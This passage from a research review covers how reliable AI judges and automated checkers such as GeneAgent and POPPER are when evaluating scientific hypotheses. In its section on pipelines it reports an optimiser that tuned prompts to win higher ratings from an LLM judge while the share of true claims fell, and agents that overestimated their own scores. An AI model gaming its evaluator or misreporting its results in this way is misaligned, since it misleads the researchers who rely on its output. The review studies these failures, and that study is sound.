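A judge can usually increase its specificity by requiring a higher probability before it accepts a claim, but it then also rejects more true claims. Suppose a judge ranks a true claim above a false one 75% of the time, like Claude Opus 5 in the biology test, and its scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that rejects 95% of the false claims would accept only about a quarter of the true ones. Out of 100 proposals, 10 of them true, the judge would accept two or three true mechanisms and four or five false ones. About 35% of the accepted mechanisms would then be true, compared with the 69% in the table, which requires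 a much better judge.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

One remedy is to use several judges and accept only the mechanisms they all accept. A second judge with a specificity of 0.50 would reject about half of the 45 false mechanisms that the first judge accepted if its errors were independent of the first judge's, but none of them if both judges made the same errors.

Most real pairs of judges fall somewhere in between. If each judge wrongly accepts a false claim with probability e, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on false claims, the chance that both accept it is

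e² + ρe(1 − e).

| Errors of the two judges | False mechanisms accepted by both | Share of accepted mechanisms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 22 or 23 | 31% |
| Correlated (ρ = 0.56) | 35 | 22% |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 45 | 18% |

The middle value comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, even though they come from three different companies. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The task involved no scientific mechanisms, so the correlation for those could be higher or lower.

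Researchers often express this loss as a number of effective votes. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

For the three models from different companies, the formula gives 1.4 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found a correlation of 0.39, which gives about 2.2 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6 votes, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as the number of judges, k, grows.

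Mixing strong and weak models can make their errors more independent. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a panel of six leading models and five small open ones had 3.8 effective votes. But the weaker judges also added errors, and the panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three strong models alone.

Models also share mistakes about laboratory experiments. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, asked agents built on 12 models to rank experimental conditions by their results, for example which of 13 additives would give the highest yield in a chemical reaction. On the 100 public tasks, the agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. The agents shared a tendency to rank conditions as if results rose or fell steadily with a variable such as temperature or concentration.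 In the groups of conditions where Tu and colleagues could check for this pattern, it appeared in a quarter of the agents' rankings but only 11% of the measured results.

Agreement among several models is weak evidence for a mechanism, especially if they could all have learned the same plausible idea from the same papers. A second judge helps more if it has different information, such as a new measurement.

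### Pipelines that filter their own ideas

Even a weak judge can reduce laboratory work. If 10 of 100 candidates are true, a judge with a recall of 1.0 and a specificity of 0.50 keeps all 10 and rejects 45 of the 90 false ones, so researchers run 55 experiments instead of 100. But if a pipeline reports those 55 candidates as findings without testing them, 45 of the findings are false.

Having a model reconsider its own answer may not help either. In 317 runs of the laboratory prediction test, an agent changed a complete ranking before submitting it. The changes improved the score about as often as they reduced it, and the average gain was almost zero. Agents that predicted their own score overestimated it by 0.20 on average, on a scale where random guessing gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

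A pipeline can also learn to produce claims that its judge will accept. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) studied this using claims about the design of small neural networks, which they could check against two existing tables of complete results. A typical claim was that changing one part of a network helps more when another part has a certain setting. Only 11% of the possible claims in one table and 14% in the other were true.

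An AI optimiser repeatedly revised the instructions for proposing claims so that Claude Opus 5.5 would rate the claims higher for novelty and quality. The ratings rose, but the share of claims that were true was between 46% and 68% lower than with a plain request for ten hypotheses. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the first table, the share fell from 79% to 43%. The optimiser had banned two types of claim because experts would find them obvious, and those types were the most often true. These results come from a single run of the optimiser, and other runs might reduce the share of true claims less.

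Sonnet's original 79% is also a reminder that 10 true mechanisms in 100 is an assumption. A model that knows an area well can propose true claims far more often than chance, which makes the judge's job easier. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for new mechanisms in biology or medicine, where there is no table of correct answers to check against.

Yang and Shi also had Sonnet draft 30 claims and then, in a separate step, keep the ten it considered likely but expected other models to doubt. Of these, 83% were true, against 79% for direct requests. The selected claims were also true more often than a panel of other models had predicted, and this gap was about 1.8 claims per set of ten larger than for direct requests. Keeping the claims Sonnet considered most likely gave almost the same share of true claims, 82%, but without this second benefit.

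The evidence for this filter comes from only one model and one table, and much of the gain depends on about ten recurring claims. Sonnet also did not clearly follow the rule. When asked separately, it rated only 27% of the claims it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had discarded.

Judges' ratings are also a poor substitute for expert opinion, because the two agree only weakly, according to *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026). Developers who want to rely on a judge need to test it on many more than six claims they know to be false. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge's specificity is at least 0.95 would require it to reject 59 false claims without a mistake. Those claims should come from the pipeline itself, because a judge that rejects random errors may still accept errors the pipeline has learned to make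 convincing.

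## How 6,749 scientists rated AI hypotheses about their own papers

Human experts can rate hypotheses in place of an LLM judge. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (June 2026, revised August), Bao, Evans and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had proposed for the problems in the scientists' own papers. The models proposed "no effect" less often than people did, and scientists found an idea more believable when it resembled their own. But the ratings are opinions, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true.

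Such opinions can help researchers decide what to test first. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) describe a survey of more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output.

### A puzzle without its answer

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology (68%), medicine (20%), social science (9%) and chemistry (3%). They used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract from each paper background facts, the puzzle it addressed and the authors' hypotheses. In one example, the background is that some lenders make small loans to groups whose members are all responsible if one defaults. The puzzle is why borrowers repay these loans more reliably than individual loans. The human hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another.

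The team then gave 26 models the background and the puzzle, but not the authors' hypotheses, and asked for new hypotheses. They discarded any background or puzzle containing a sentence too close to the authors' answer. Nineteen were chat models, such as GPT-4o, that answered without a long reasoning step. Five were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, and two were "deep research" agents that could search the web. All 26 date from 2025 or earlier and none comes from Anthropic, so the results may not hold for the best current models.

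The team invited 112,101 authors, and 6,749 scientists took part. Each participant received five hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another, and rated their novelty, feasibility (how easily someone could test the idea) and probability of being true from 1 to 9. Participants also said how likely they would be to study each hypothesis in a new paper. Of those who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

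Only about 6% of the invited authors participated. They resembled the rest in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI, but people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond. The participants rated only AI hypotheses, so the study cannot show whether they would have preferred human ones.

Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field. In a pilot survey of 400 scientists, 241 were at least content with the AI ideas. The others were sceptical and described them as "superficially plausible yet lacking substantive coherence".

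### Why models seldom propose "no effect"

For the group loans, a null hypothesis would be that shared responsibility does not affect repayment. Borrowers who join groups might instead be more reliable than their credit records suggest. People rarely proposed null hypotheses, and all 26 models, including the agents with web search, proposed them even less often.

Bao and colleagues suspect the training text is the cause. Scientists often leave negative results unpublished (the file drawer problem), so the text contains far more about effects than about their absence. Writing a good null hypothesis also requires knowing what a field expects, because countless pairs of things are unrelated and a missing link is worth reporting only when people thought there was one. Much of this knowledge is in laboratory notebooks, rejected grant applications and conversations about what failed, which are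 not in the training text.

The study did not test this explanation. The instructions may also have discouraged null hypotheses by calling for "publishable, novel" ones. The puzzles tended to assume an effect as well. For example, "no difference" is an odd answer to the question of why group loans do better. People also had the advantage of hindsight, because their hypotheses came from finished papers, and an author who had found no effect could present that as the hypothesis from the start.

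The count of null hypotheses is also approximate, because a program identified them from word patterns such as "no relationship". The program was 99.5% accurate on examples written by a language model, but half of those were null hypotheses, which are much rarer in practice. If one hypothesis in 100 were null, an error rate of 0.5% would produce about one false positive for every two null hypotheses correctly identified. Such errors would make the difference between people and models harder to see, but would not create it by themselves.

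### Explanations for effects that do not exist

A system that seldom answers "no effect" will explain almost any pattern it receives, including those due to chance. If 30 of 100 patterns have no real effect behind them, a system that says "no effect" for only 2% of those 30 (a specificity of 0.02) will write about 29 false explanations. If it recognised half of them, it would write 15. Knowing more biology lowers this number only if it helps the system notice that an effect is missing.

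False patterns are common even in published research. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project in which 292 researchers repeated 164 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the findings were replicated. A failed repeat does not prove that the effect is absent, because the new study may have been too small or differed in some important way. Still, a model that treats all 164 findings as true could generate explanations for dozens of effects that do not exist.

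Models also tend to find effects when they play the participants in an experiment. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, had models respond to scenarios from psychology and management experiments. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), the models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in the original studies. But when the original study found no effect, the models produced a statistically significant one 68% to 83% of the time.

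If the original studies were right, the models had good recall but a specificity of only 17% to 32%. Cui and colleagues point out that the models' answers vary less than people's, which makes small effects easier to detect. Some of the extra effects could therefore be real ones that the original studies missed. The models may also exaggerate effects, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

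A model's failure to propose a null hypothesis does little harm if someone then tests its idea properly, because the test compares the idea with "no effect" anyway. It can do more harm when people act on an explanation without testing it, or when the model's suggestions determine what they study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that scientists exploring research directions often ask ChatGPT what to investigate. If it rarely suggests checking whether an accepted effect exists, fewer people may check.

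### Null claims in 39 million papers

Bao and colleagues also ran their null-claim detector on the abstracts of 38.9 million medical and social science papers published from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of the medical abstracts and 77% of the social science abstracts contained no null claim. This share had been falling, perhaps because researchers were preregistering more studies and taking failed replications more seriously. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the share rose sharply in both fields, especially in medicine.

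Bao and colleagues attribute the rise to language models, but the timing does not prove it. Papers take months or years to produce, so much of the work published in early 2023 predates ChatGPT. The mix of topics, journals and countries may also have changed, particularly in medicine after the pandemic.

Medicine uses more AI than social science, which fits the explanation, but the two fields differ in many other ways. The measure of AI use also counts papers that mention AI as a method or topic, and it does not identify which authors used ChatGPT. Medicine was already ahead on this measure before chatbots.

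The findings may not have changed. A chatbot used to polish an abstract may replace "no significant difference" with a phrase that the detector misses, or leave out a negative result to save space. Leaving out the result would still mislead readers, but it would not mean that researchers had stopped finding null results. Better evidence would come from comparing papers written with and without a language model, within the same journal, topic and year, and checking the full text as well as the abstract.

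Bao and colleagues simulated what could happen if many studies relied on AI. Adding more studies cancels out random errors but not errors the studies share, and hiding null results makes the remaining effects look too large. With the numbers they chose, knowledge rose and then fell as AI use increased, and full automation scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means no error, or 0.76 when AI did not suppress null results.

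### What the scientists meant by "probable"

The survey defined probability as how believable a hypothesis sounds, given existing knowledge or its internal logic, and said a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive". By this definition, a surprising but true mechanism would score poorly, while a false one that reads well and fits common knowledge would score highly. For example, before the trial of encainide and flecainide, many cardiologists would probably have given a high score to the idea that suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives.

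Scientists also gave higher probability ratings to ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a program that turned each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how closely the lists matched. They compared each idea with others rated by the same scientist, so differences in how generously scientists rate could not explain the result.

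The table shows how the ratings changed when similarity increased by 0.1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The changes are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Rating, from 1 to 9 | Change when similarity rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Probability of being true | +0.34 |
| Feasibility | +0.23 |
| Novelty | −0.32 |

These differences are modest, and a preference for familiar ideas is sometimes reasonable. The scientists had studied these problems and often had data that supported their own hypotheses. If a hypothesis is true, a similar one from a model is more likely to be true. The ratings don't show how much this knowledge, rather than attachment to their own ideas, influenced the scientists.

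The evidence of bias is stronger for what the scientists wanted to study. Even among ideas they rated equally novel, feasible and probable, they preferred those closer to their own. Practical reasons, such as having the right equipment, may explain part of this, although the feasibility ratings should already account for some of them. Senior scientists were also less willing than junior scientists to pursue AI ideas, but they did not rate the ideas as less likely to be true. An expert's willingness to study a hypothesis is therefore a poor guide to whether they believe it.

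One extra point for probability raised a scientist's willingness to study an idea about two and a half times as much as one extra point for novelty or feasibility, the other two ratings. This preference for probable ideas was stronger in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failed experiments cost more. Favoring probable ideas can be a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it gives a plausible false mechanism a better chance of getting money and time than a true one that seems unlikely.

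Funding agencies may favour familiar ideas too. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants* that scientists who use generative AI to help write grant applications tend to propose topics closer to recently funded projects. At the US National Institutes of Health, applications with heavy AI use won funding more often. Those applications may also have been better written, so this does not prove that reviewers rewarded familiarity.

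### Can a model learn experts' judgments?

Bao and colleagues had three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, rate the hypotheses using the same definitions and scales as the scientists. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, so one set accounts for at most about 12% of the variation in the other. The models scored almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme scores where appropriate barely helped.

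The team then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, to predict the scientists' preferences. For each hypothesis, the model produces a score r for each quality, such as probability. For two hypotheses A and B, the chance that a scientist rates A higher is

P(A above B) = 1 / [1 + e^(r_B − r_A)].

If A's score is 0.7 higher than B's, for example, the predicted chance is 67%. Training adjusts the scores to better match the scientists' choices, and can require a wider gap between the scores when a scientist's ratings were far apart.

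The table shows how often each method picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, choosing between two hypotheses | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each hypothesis separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |

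The last row makes the untrained model look worse than it is, because the model often gave both hypotheses the same rating. That counted as a wrong answer, since the test contained no ties. When the model had to choose between the hypotheses, it scored much closer to the trained model. But the untrained models' choices could change when the team swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

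For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated that two conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time. The trained model scores higher, but its task may be easier. It predicts the choices of one scientist at a time, whereas two reviewers may disagree because they have different standards.

The trained model receives the scientist's own hypotheses along with the one it scores. Since scientists find ideas like their own more believable, the model can improve its predictions by learning to favour such ideas. A pipeline that used the model as a judge could then reproduce that preference on a large scale. This weakness is different from the low specificity of many LLM judges, and better agreement with experts would not fix it.

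The 67% for probability measures how well the model predicts which hypothesis a scientist will find more believable, not how often that hypothesis is true. To measure that, researchers would have to test a random sample of the rated hypotheses in experiments, including some that the scientists thought were wrong. Testing only the ones they favoured could not show whether the ratings separate true hypotheses from false ones.

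## Two programs that check proposed explanations: GeneAgent and POPPER

Two programs from 2025 look for evidence about a hypothesis, whereas ratings from scientists and LLM judges are opinions. GeneAgent compares the statements in an explanation with biological databases. POPPER works out what else should be true if a hypothesis is correct and tests that on data. Both catch errors, but a false mechanism can still pass either check.

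### What a group of genes has in common

Many biology experiments produce a list of genes. Researchers might treat cells with a drug and find 50 genes whose activity changes. They then ask what the genes have in common, because a shared function such as DNA repair suggests how the drug works. The usual method, enrichment analysis, compares the list with thousands of gene sets of known function and reports the sets that overlap with it more than expected by chance.

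The most significant match can be absurd. For one group of 16 interacting proteins from cancer research, it was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion". Only five genes have that label in the database, and three of them were in the group.

In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do better. They gave each model a list of genes and asked it to name their shared function, explain it in an essay and give a confidence score from 0 to 1. For the 16 proteins, OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed a role in regulating a system that marks other proteins for destruction. This fitted the group much better, although the role of some of the proteins was speculative.

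Across 1,000 gene sets with known functions, GPT-4's name closely matched the official name 60% of the time and described a broader function another 13% of the time. Four scientists also checked 403 sentences from its essays on experimental gene lists. They could verify every fact in 88% of the sentences, and most of the others contained speculation rather than a clear error.

### Lists of random genes

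A negative control is a test in which the correct result is to find nothing. Genes picked at random should have no function in common, so a model given such a list should not name one. With a real list, researchers might miss a plausible wrong answer, but any explanation of a random list is almost certainly false. The test therefore measures specificity directly. Here the random genes are the model's input, whereas the audit of Kosmos used them as a comparison for a finished claim.

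Hu and colleagues tested five models on real gene sets, sets with half the genes replaced at random, and fully random sets. The instructions let a model answer "system of unrelated proteins" with a confidence of zero. GPT-4 did this for 87% of the random sets and reported at least medium confidence for 96% of the real ones. The other four models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2 70b) wrongly reported confidence in their answers for random sets. GPT-3.5 had been about as good as GPT-4 at naming real sets, so a model can be good at explaining real patterns and still fail to detect when there is no pattern.

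Ordinary enrichment analysis did worse than GPT-4 on this test. It reported a significant function for 27% of the random sets, although the correction for multiple testing is meant to keep that figure to about 5%.

These results are dated, since Hu and colleagues submitted the study in 2023 and published it online in November 2024. A later experiment, reported by Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, was less encouraging. It used GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, with a modified version of the same prompt. The model's average confidence was 0.75 for real gene sets and 0.69 for fully random ones. The prompt asked for up to five functions per set, and the model gave more than 99% of the maximum number even when every gene was random.

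The newer model is not necessarily worse, because asking for five functions may make a model less likely to answer that there are none. But the result shows that GPT-4's 87% depended on a particular model and prompt, so a laboratory that changes either would need to repeat the test with random genes.

Tan and colleagues proposed a separate statistical test to replace the model's confidence. It compares written descriptions by meaning, much as Bao and colleagues did with hypotheses, to check whether the genes on the list are closer to the proposed function than other genes are. The test accepted 83.2% of the functions proposed for real sets, 43.2% of those for half-random sets and 6.4% of those for random sets. However, it cannot distinguish a gene that activates a function from one that suppresses it, so it could accept a false mechanism in which the direction is reversed.

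Newer models do well on a simpler kind of meaningless input. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, asked 57 models how much they knew about 200 invented bacterial species, such as "Solispira lumina". The prompt allowed them to answer that a species was not real. GPT-5 did so for 97.5% of the names and the smaller GPT-5 nano for 99.5%, but Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, did so for only 8%. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) likewise found that larger and newer models were better at recognising gene questions with no right answer, though their success varied between questions about a gene's synonyms and questions about its location on a chromosome.

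An invented name is easier for a model to catch than a random gene list. A model can reject "Solispira lumina" because the name does not appear in its training data. Every gene on a random list is real and has published functions, so the model has to identify that those functions are unrelated.

Random lists are also a limited test because many false patterns in real experiments are not random. For example, if one sample contains more immune cells than another, many immune genes will differ in activity between them. Those genes do share a function, so a model that rejects every random list could still name that function and wrongly attribute the difference to a drug.

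### How GeneAgent checks its own draft

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, added a checking stage to GPT-4. They used the version from June 2023 and the prompt from Hu and colleagues. GeneAgent works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 drafts a name for the genes' shared function and an essay explaining it.
2. GeneAgent turns the name into short claims, such as that certain genes on the list take part in a particular signalling pathway.
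3. For each claim, a checking agent looks up the genes in some of 18 databases. These cover known pathways, the functions of individual genes, links to disease and interactions between proteins.
4. The agent compares the claim with what it found and marks it as supported, partially supported or refuted.
5. GeneAgent revises the name and essay, then splits the revised essay into claims and checks those too, along with the new name. It uses this second report to write the final version.

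Unlike a model that only rereads its own draft, the checking agent therefore has information that GPT-4 did not write.

Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets with known functions. To prevent it from looking up the answers, they blocked its most direct route to the database each set came from. The names GeneAgent gave the sets were closer to the official ones than GPT-4's were, but the average improvement was small. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, average similarity rose from 0.689 with GPT-4 to 0.705 with GeneAgent for the largest group of sets, from 0.708 to 0.761 for the second and from 0.722 to 0.736 for the third. The gain was clearer among the best answers, where GeneAgent produced 170 names with a similarity above 0.9, compared with 104 for GPT-4.

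GeneAgent generated 15,903 claims about these sets. It marked 84% as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, and reached no clear verdict on most of the rest. Of the 1,106 sets, 794 had at least one claim without full support, and GeneAgent revised its text for 703 of them.

The paper's best-known figure is that 92% of these self-checks were correct. It comes from a manual review of 132 claims about ten gene sets, less than 1% of all the claims, in which reviewers judged 122 of the verdicts correct. If the claims were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 87% to 96%, but the range should be wider because claims about the same genes tend to succeed or fail together.

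The reviewers also judged each verdict against the database entries that GeneAgent had retrieved, so the 92% measures how well GeneAgent interprets those entries, not how often its explanations are true. A verdict could count as correct even if the entry it followed was wrong or irrelevant to the experiment.

### What databases cannot settle

A database can confirm that a gene belongs to a pathway, but not that the pathway caused the result of a new experiment. Wang and colleagues also tested GeneAgent on seven gene sets from mouse melanoma cells, using names from KEGG, a pathway database, as the reference. For one set of 36 genes, the reference name was "Coronavirus disease 2019", although the cells came from a cancer study. GeneAgent linked 33 of the genes to the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins, and named the set accordingly. This name made more sense than the reference, because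 KEGG's COVID-19 pathway includes many ribosomal genes.

GeneAgent exactly matched the reference names for two of the other sets, including "Rap1 signaling pathway". These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because GeneAgent can search the KEGG database and may have found the names there instead of working them out.

Databases are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that GeneAgent sometimes rejected a correct name because the databases did not cover it, and sometimes accepted a wrong one after consulting an unsuitable database. GeneAgent is therefore less suited to checking new mechanisms, as is KnowHD, which checks a hypothesis's rationale against published papers.

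As with KnowHD, a false conclusion can rest on well-supported claims. If GeneAgent wrote an essay about how each of 20 random genes affects cell growth, the databases might support nearly every sentence, because many genes affect growth at least indirectly. All the gene sets in the main evaluation had a known function, so the results do not show whether GeneAgent would refuse to name a function for a random set.

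### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced POPPER in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. It checks hypotheses by analysing data, whereas GeneAgent looks up what is already known. They named it after Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can try to refute a theory but cannot prove it. A typical hypothesis for POPPER to check is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein that immune cells use as a signal.

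In POPPER, a design agent first proposes a testable consequence of the hypothesis. If ZAP70 regulates IL-2, for instance, tissues with more ZAP70 activity might also have more activity in genes related to IL-2. POPPER gives the design agent each dataset's column names but not the data, so the agent cannot choose a test based on its result. A second model then scores how relevant the test is to the hypothesis, and POPPER discards tests with low scores. An execution agent writes and runs the code for the remaining tests and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

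Each of POPPER's tests tries to refute the null hypothesis, here that ZAP70 does not regulate IL-2, rather than the proposed hypothesis that it does. A significant result supports the proposed hypothesis. A non-significant result counts slightly against it but does not refute it, because the data may be too limited to show the effect.

POPPER repeats this process until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit of three or five tests, depending on the benchmark. Repeated testing makes a false positive more likely, as does searching through many genes. If a researcher runs up to five independent tests at the 5% level and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 23%.

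### Combining the evidence with e-values

POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Huang and colleagues use the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The e-values in their example correspond to κ = 0.5, which gives

e = 0.5 / √p.

A p-value of 0.01 then becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5. The break-even point is a p-value of 0.25, which gives an e-value of 1.

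An e-value can be thought of as the payout from a fair bet against the null hypothesis. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes the whole amount on every test, so each result multiplies the total by its e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to make money, no matter how many bets they place or when they stop. The average final total is at most $1, so the chance of ending with $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would be enough by itself to push the average above $1.

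For an error rate of α, POPPER therefore accepts the hypothesis once the product of the e-values reaches 1/α. That is 20 for an error rate of 5%. Here is an example with three tests:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 3.5 | 44 |

After two tests, the product is still below 20, so POPPER continues. After the third it is about 44, and POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Each p-value is below 0.05, so the hypothesis would have passed an ordinary significance test after the first. POPPER requires stronger evidence because it can continue or stop at any point. A result would need a p-value of 0.000625 or lower to pass in a single test.

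Huang and colleagues chose an error rate of 10% for their own experiments, which lowers the threshold to 10. In the ZAP70 example, the first test had a p-value of 1, which halved the product to 0.5. The second, on gene activity across tissues, had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants and immune traits, had a p-value of 0.00047. The paper gives a final product of 30.78, which matches the formula only if the third test also counted as 0.5. Without that penalty the product would be about 61, so the hypothesis passes either way.

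The guarantee holds only under three conditions:

- If the main hypothesis is false, there must also be no effect in any of the tests.
- Each p-value must be valid given the results of the earlier tests. Fresh data for each test would help to ensure this.
- The decision to stop can depend only on results so far.

The third condition is easy to meet. The other two depend largely on the judgement of language models.

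### How POPPER performed

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including biology, sociology and economics. They also tested it on hypotheses about which genes regulate IL-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune signal. The correct answers for these came from laboratory experiments that raised or lowered gene activity in immune cells. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the datasets, which breaks any relationship between them.

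The table shows results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. In each cell, the first number is for the six fields, the second for IL-2 and the third for interferon-gamma.

| Method | False hypotheses accepted | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3%, 8.2%, 8.5% | 63.8%, 58.0%, 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4%, 34.0%, 30.0% | 61.0%, 89.7%, 71.7% |
| POPPER with an older way of combining p-values | 31.1%, 26.4%, 17.3% | 74.1%, 80.0%, 65.0% |
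| A general-purpose coding agent | 7.8%, 0%, 0% | 38.3%, 1.0%, 2.0% |

POPPER kept errors close to the 10% target and accepted about 60% of the true hypotheses. The coding agent made fewer errors, but mainly because it accepted so few hypotheses, and it almost never accepted a true one about genes. The second and third rows show that both the relevance check and the e-values matter. The choice of model also matters. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about IL-2, because the formula cannot compensate for badly chosen tests or invalid p-values.

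Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also tried 18 of the IL-2 tasks, two each. Their error rates were similar to POPPER's, but they took almost ten times as long. The comparison used only nine true hypotheses and nine false ones, so it could have missed a large difference in accuracy.

As with LLM judges, most of the hypotheses that POPPER accepts may be false if true ones are rare. If 10 of 100 hypotheses were true and POPPER performed as it did on IL-2, it would accept about six true ones and seven false ones. Huang and colleagues give the extreme case, in which every hypothesis is false, so every accepted one is too. They note that researchers can use the e-values to control the share of accepted hypotheses that are false when testing many, but have not tested this themselves. To keep the expected share to 10%, one standard procedure would accept ten hypotheses out of 100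 only if each had an e-value of at least 100, instead of 10.

### A valid test of the wrong question

The record of another run shows how a statistically sound test can fail to test a mechanism. The hypothesis was that a gene called GRAP2 regulates IL-2, which is true according to the benchmark. POPPER, this time using OpenAI's o1, completed three tests on the same table of gene activity in human tissues:

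1. It measured whether GRAP2 and IL-2 activity rise and fall together across tissues (p = 0.031).
2. It checked whether tissues without GRAP2 activity also lack IL-2 activity (p = 0.183).
3. It repeated the first test after adjusting for GAPDH, a gene that is active in almost every cell (p = 0.028).

The formula gives a product of 9.9, under the threshold of 10, so POPPER designed a fourth test. The test would use the same table to compare GRAP2's correlation with those of random genes.

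The tests overlap, which conflicts with the second condition. If GRAP2 and IL-2 happen to correlate by chance in these tissues, the first and third tests will tend to give low p-values, and POPPER will count the same coincidence twice. In the extreme case, running the first test three times would give a product of about 23, well above the threshold, without adding any evidence. The design agent was instructed to avoid redundant tests, but it treated these three as different enough. Such overlap seems to have done limited harm on the benchmark, where the measured error rate stayed close to 10%.

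More seriously, all three tests measure association, which does not establish regulation, as with Kosmos's claim about CDO1. IL-2 comes mainly from T cells, a type of immune cell, so a tissue sample with many T cells will show more activity in IL-2 and in other T-cell genes. Adjusting for GAPDH does not remove this effect, because GAPDH does not indicate how many of the cells are T cells. A gene with no influence on IL-2 could therefore pass the tests. The p-values would be correct as evidence of an association, but the first condition would not be met.

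The relevance check is supposed to prevent this. It rejected two proposed tests partly because they would show only an indirect association, but it accepted the three above. It gave the test with the GAPDH adjustment a perfect score, with the rationale that the test provided "specific, mechanistic evidence". Of 90 proposed tests, the check rated about 85% as strongly relevant, while human reviewers rated 77% that way.

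POPPER's low error rate on the benchmark does not rule out this problem. Shuffling the columns removes every association, including those caused by differences in cell type. The benchmark therefore measures how often POPPER accepts a hypothesis when there is no association, but not how often it accepts a wrong cause for a real association. A harder test would use the original data for genes that had no effect on IL-2 in the laboratory.

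POPPER's failures also came mostly from faulty reasoning rather than invented facts. In 128 failed runs, the most common problem was misreading a p-value or its context (35.9%), followed by weak tests (28.1%) and tests that did not follow from the hypothesis (17.2%). Only one run contained a hallucination. In one false positive, POPPER was supposed to test whether genetic variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to IL-2. The code instead looked at variants that affect the activity of RAB39A in neutrophils, another type of immune cell. The p-value was very low but had no bearing on IL-2.

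Some later systems try to limit such errors by giving the language model less to do. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) describes an agent that interprets single-letter changes in DNA. The agent keeps fixed scientific calculations separate from the model's reasoning, tries to refute each explanation and links every verdict to a specific observation. A reader can check whether that observation is relevant to the proposed cause. This check would have exposed the RAB39A error.

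As with CDO1, a better test would be to change the gene's activity, and POPPER can use any experiment that produces a valid p-value. Researchers could switch off GRAP2 in randomly chosen T cells and compare their IL-2 production with that of untreated cells. If GRAP2 does not regulate IL-2, switching it off should not change IL-2 production, so this test meets the first condition much better than a correlation across tissues.

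The intermediate steps would still need their own tests. If GRAP2 is supposed to act by activating protein B, researchers also need to show that switching off GRAP2 makes B less active, and that restoring B's activity brings IL-2 production back.

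## AI hypotheses taken to the laboratory

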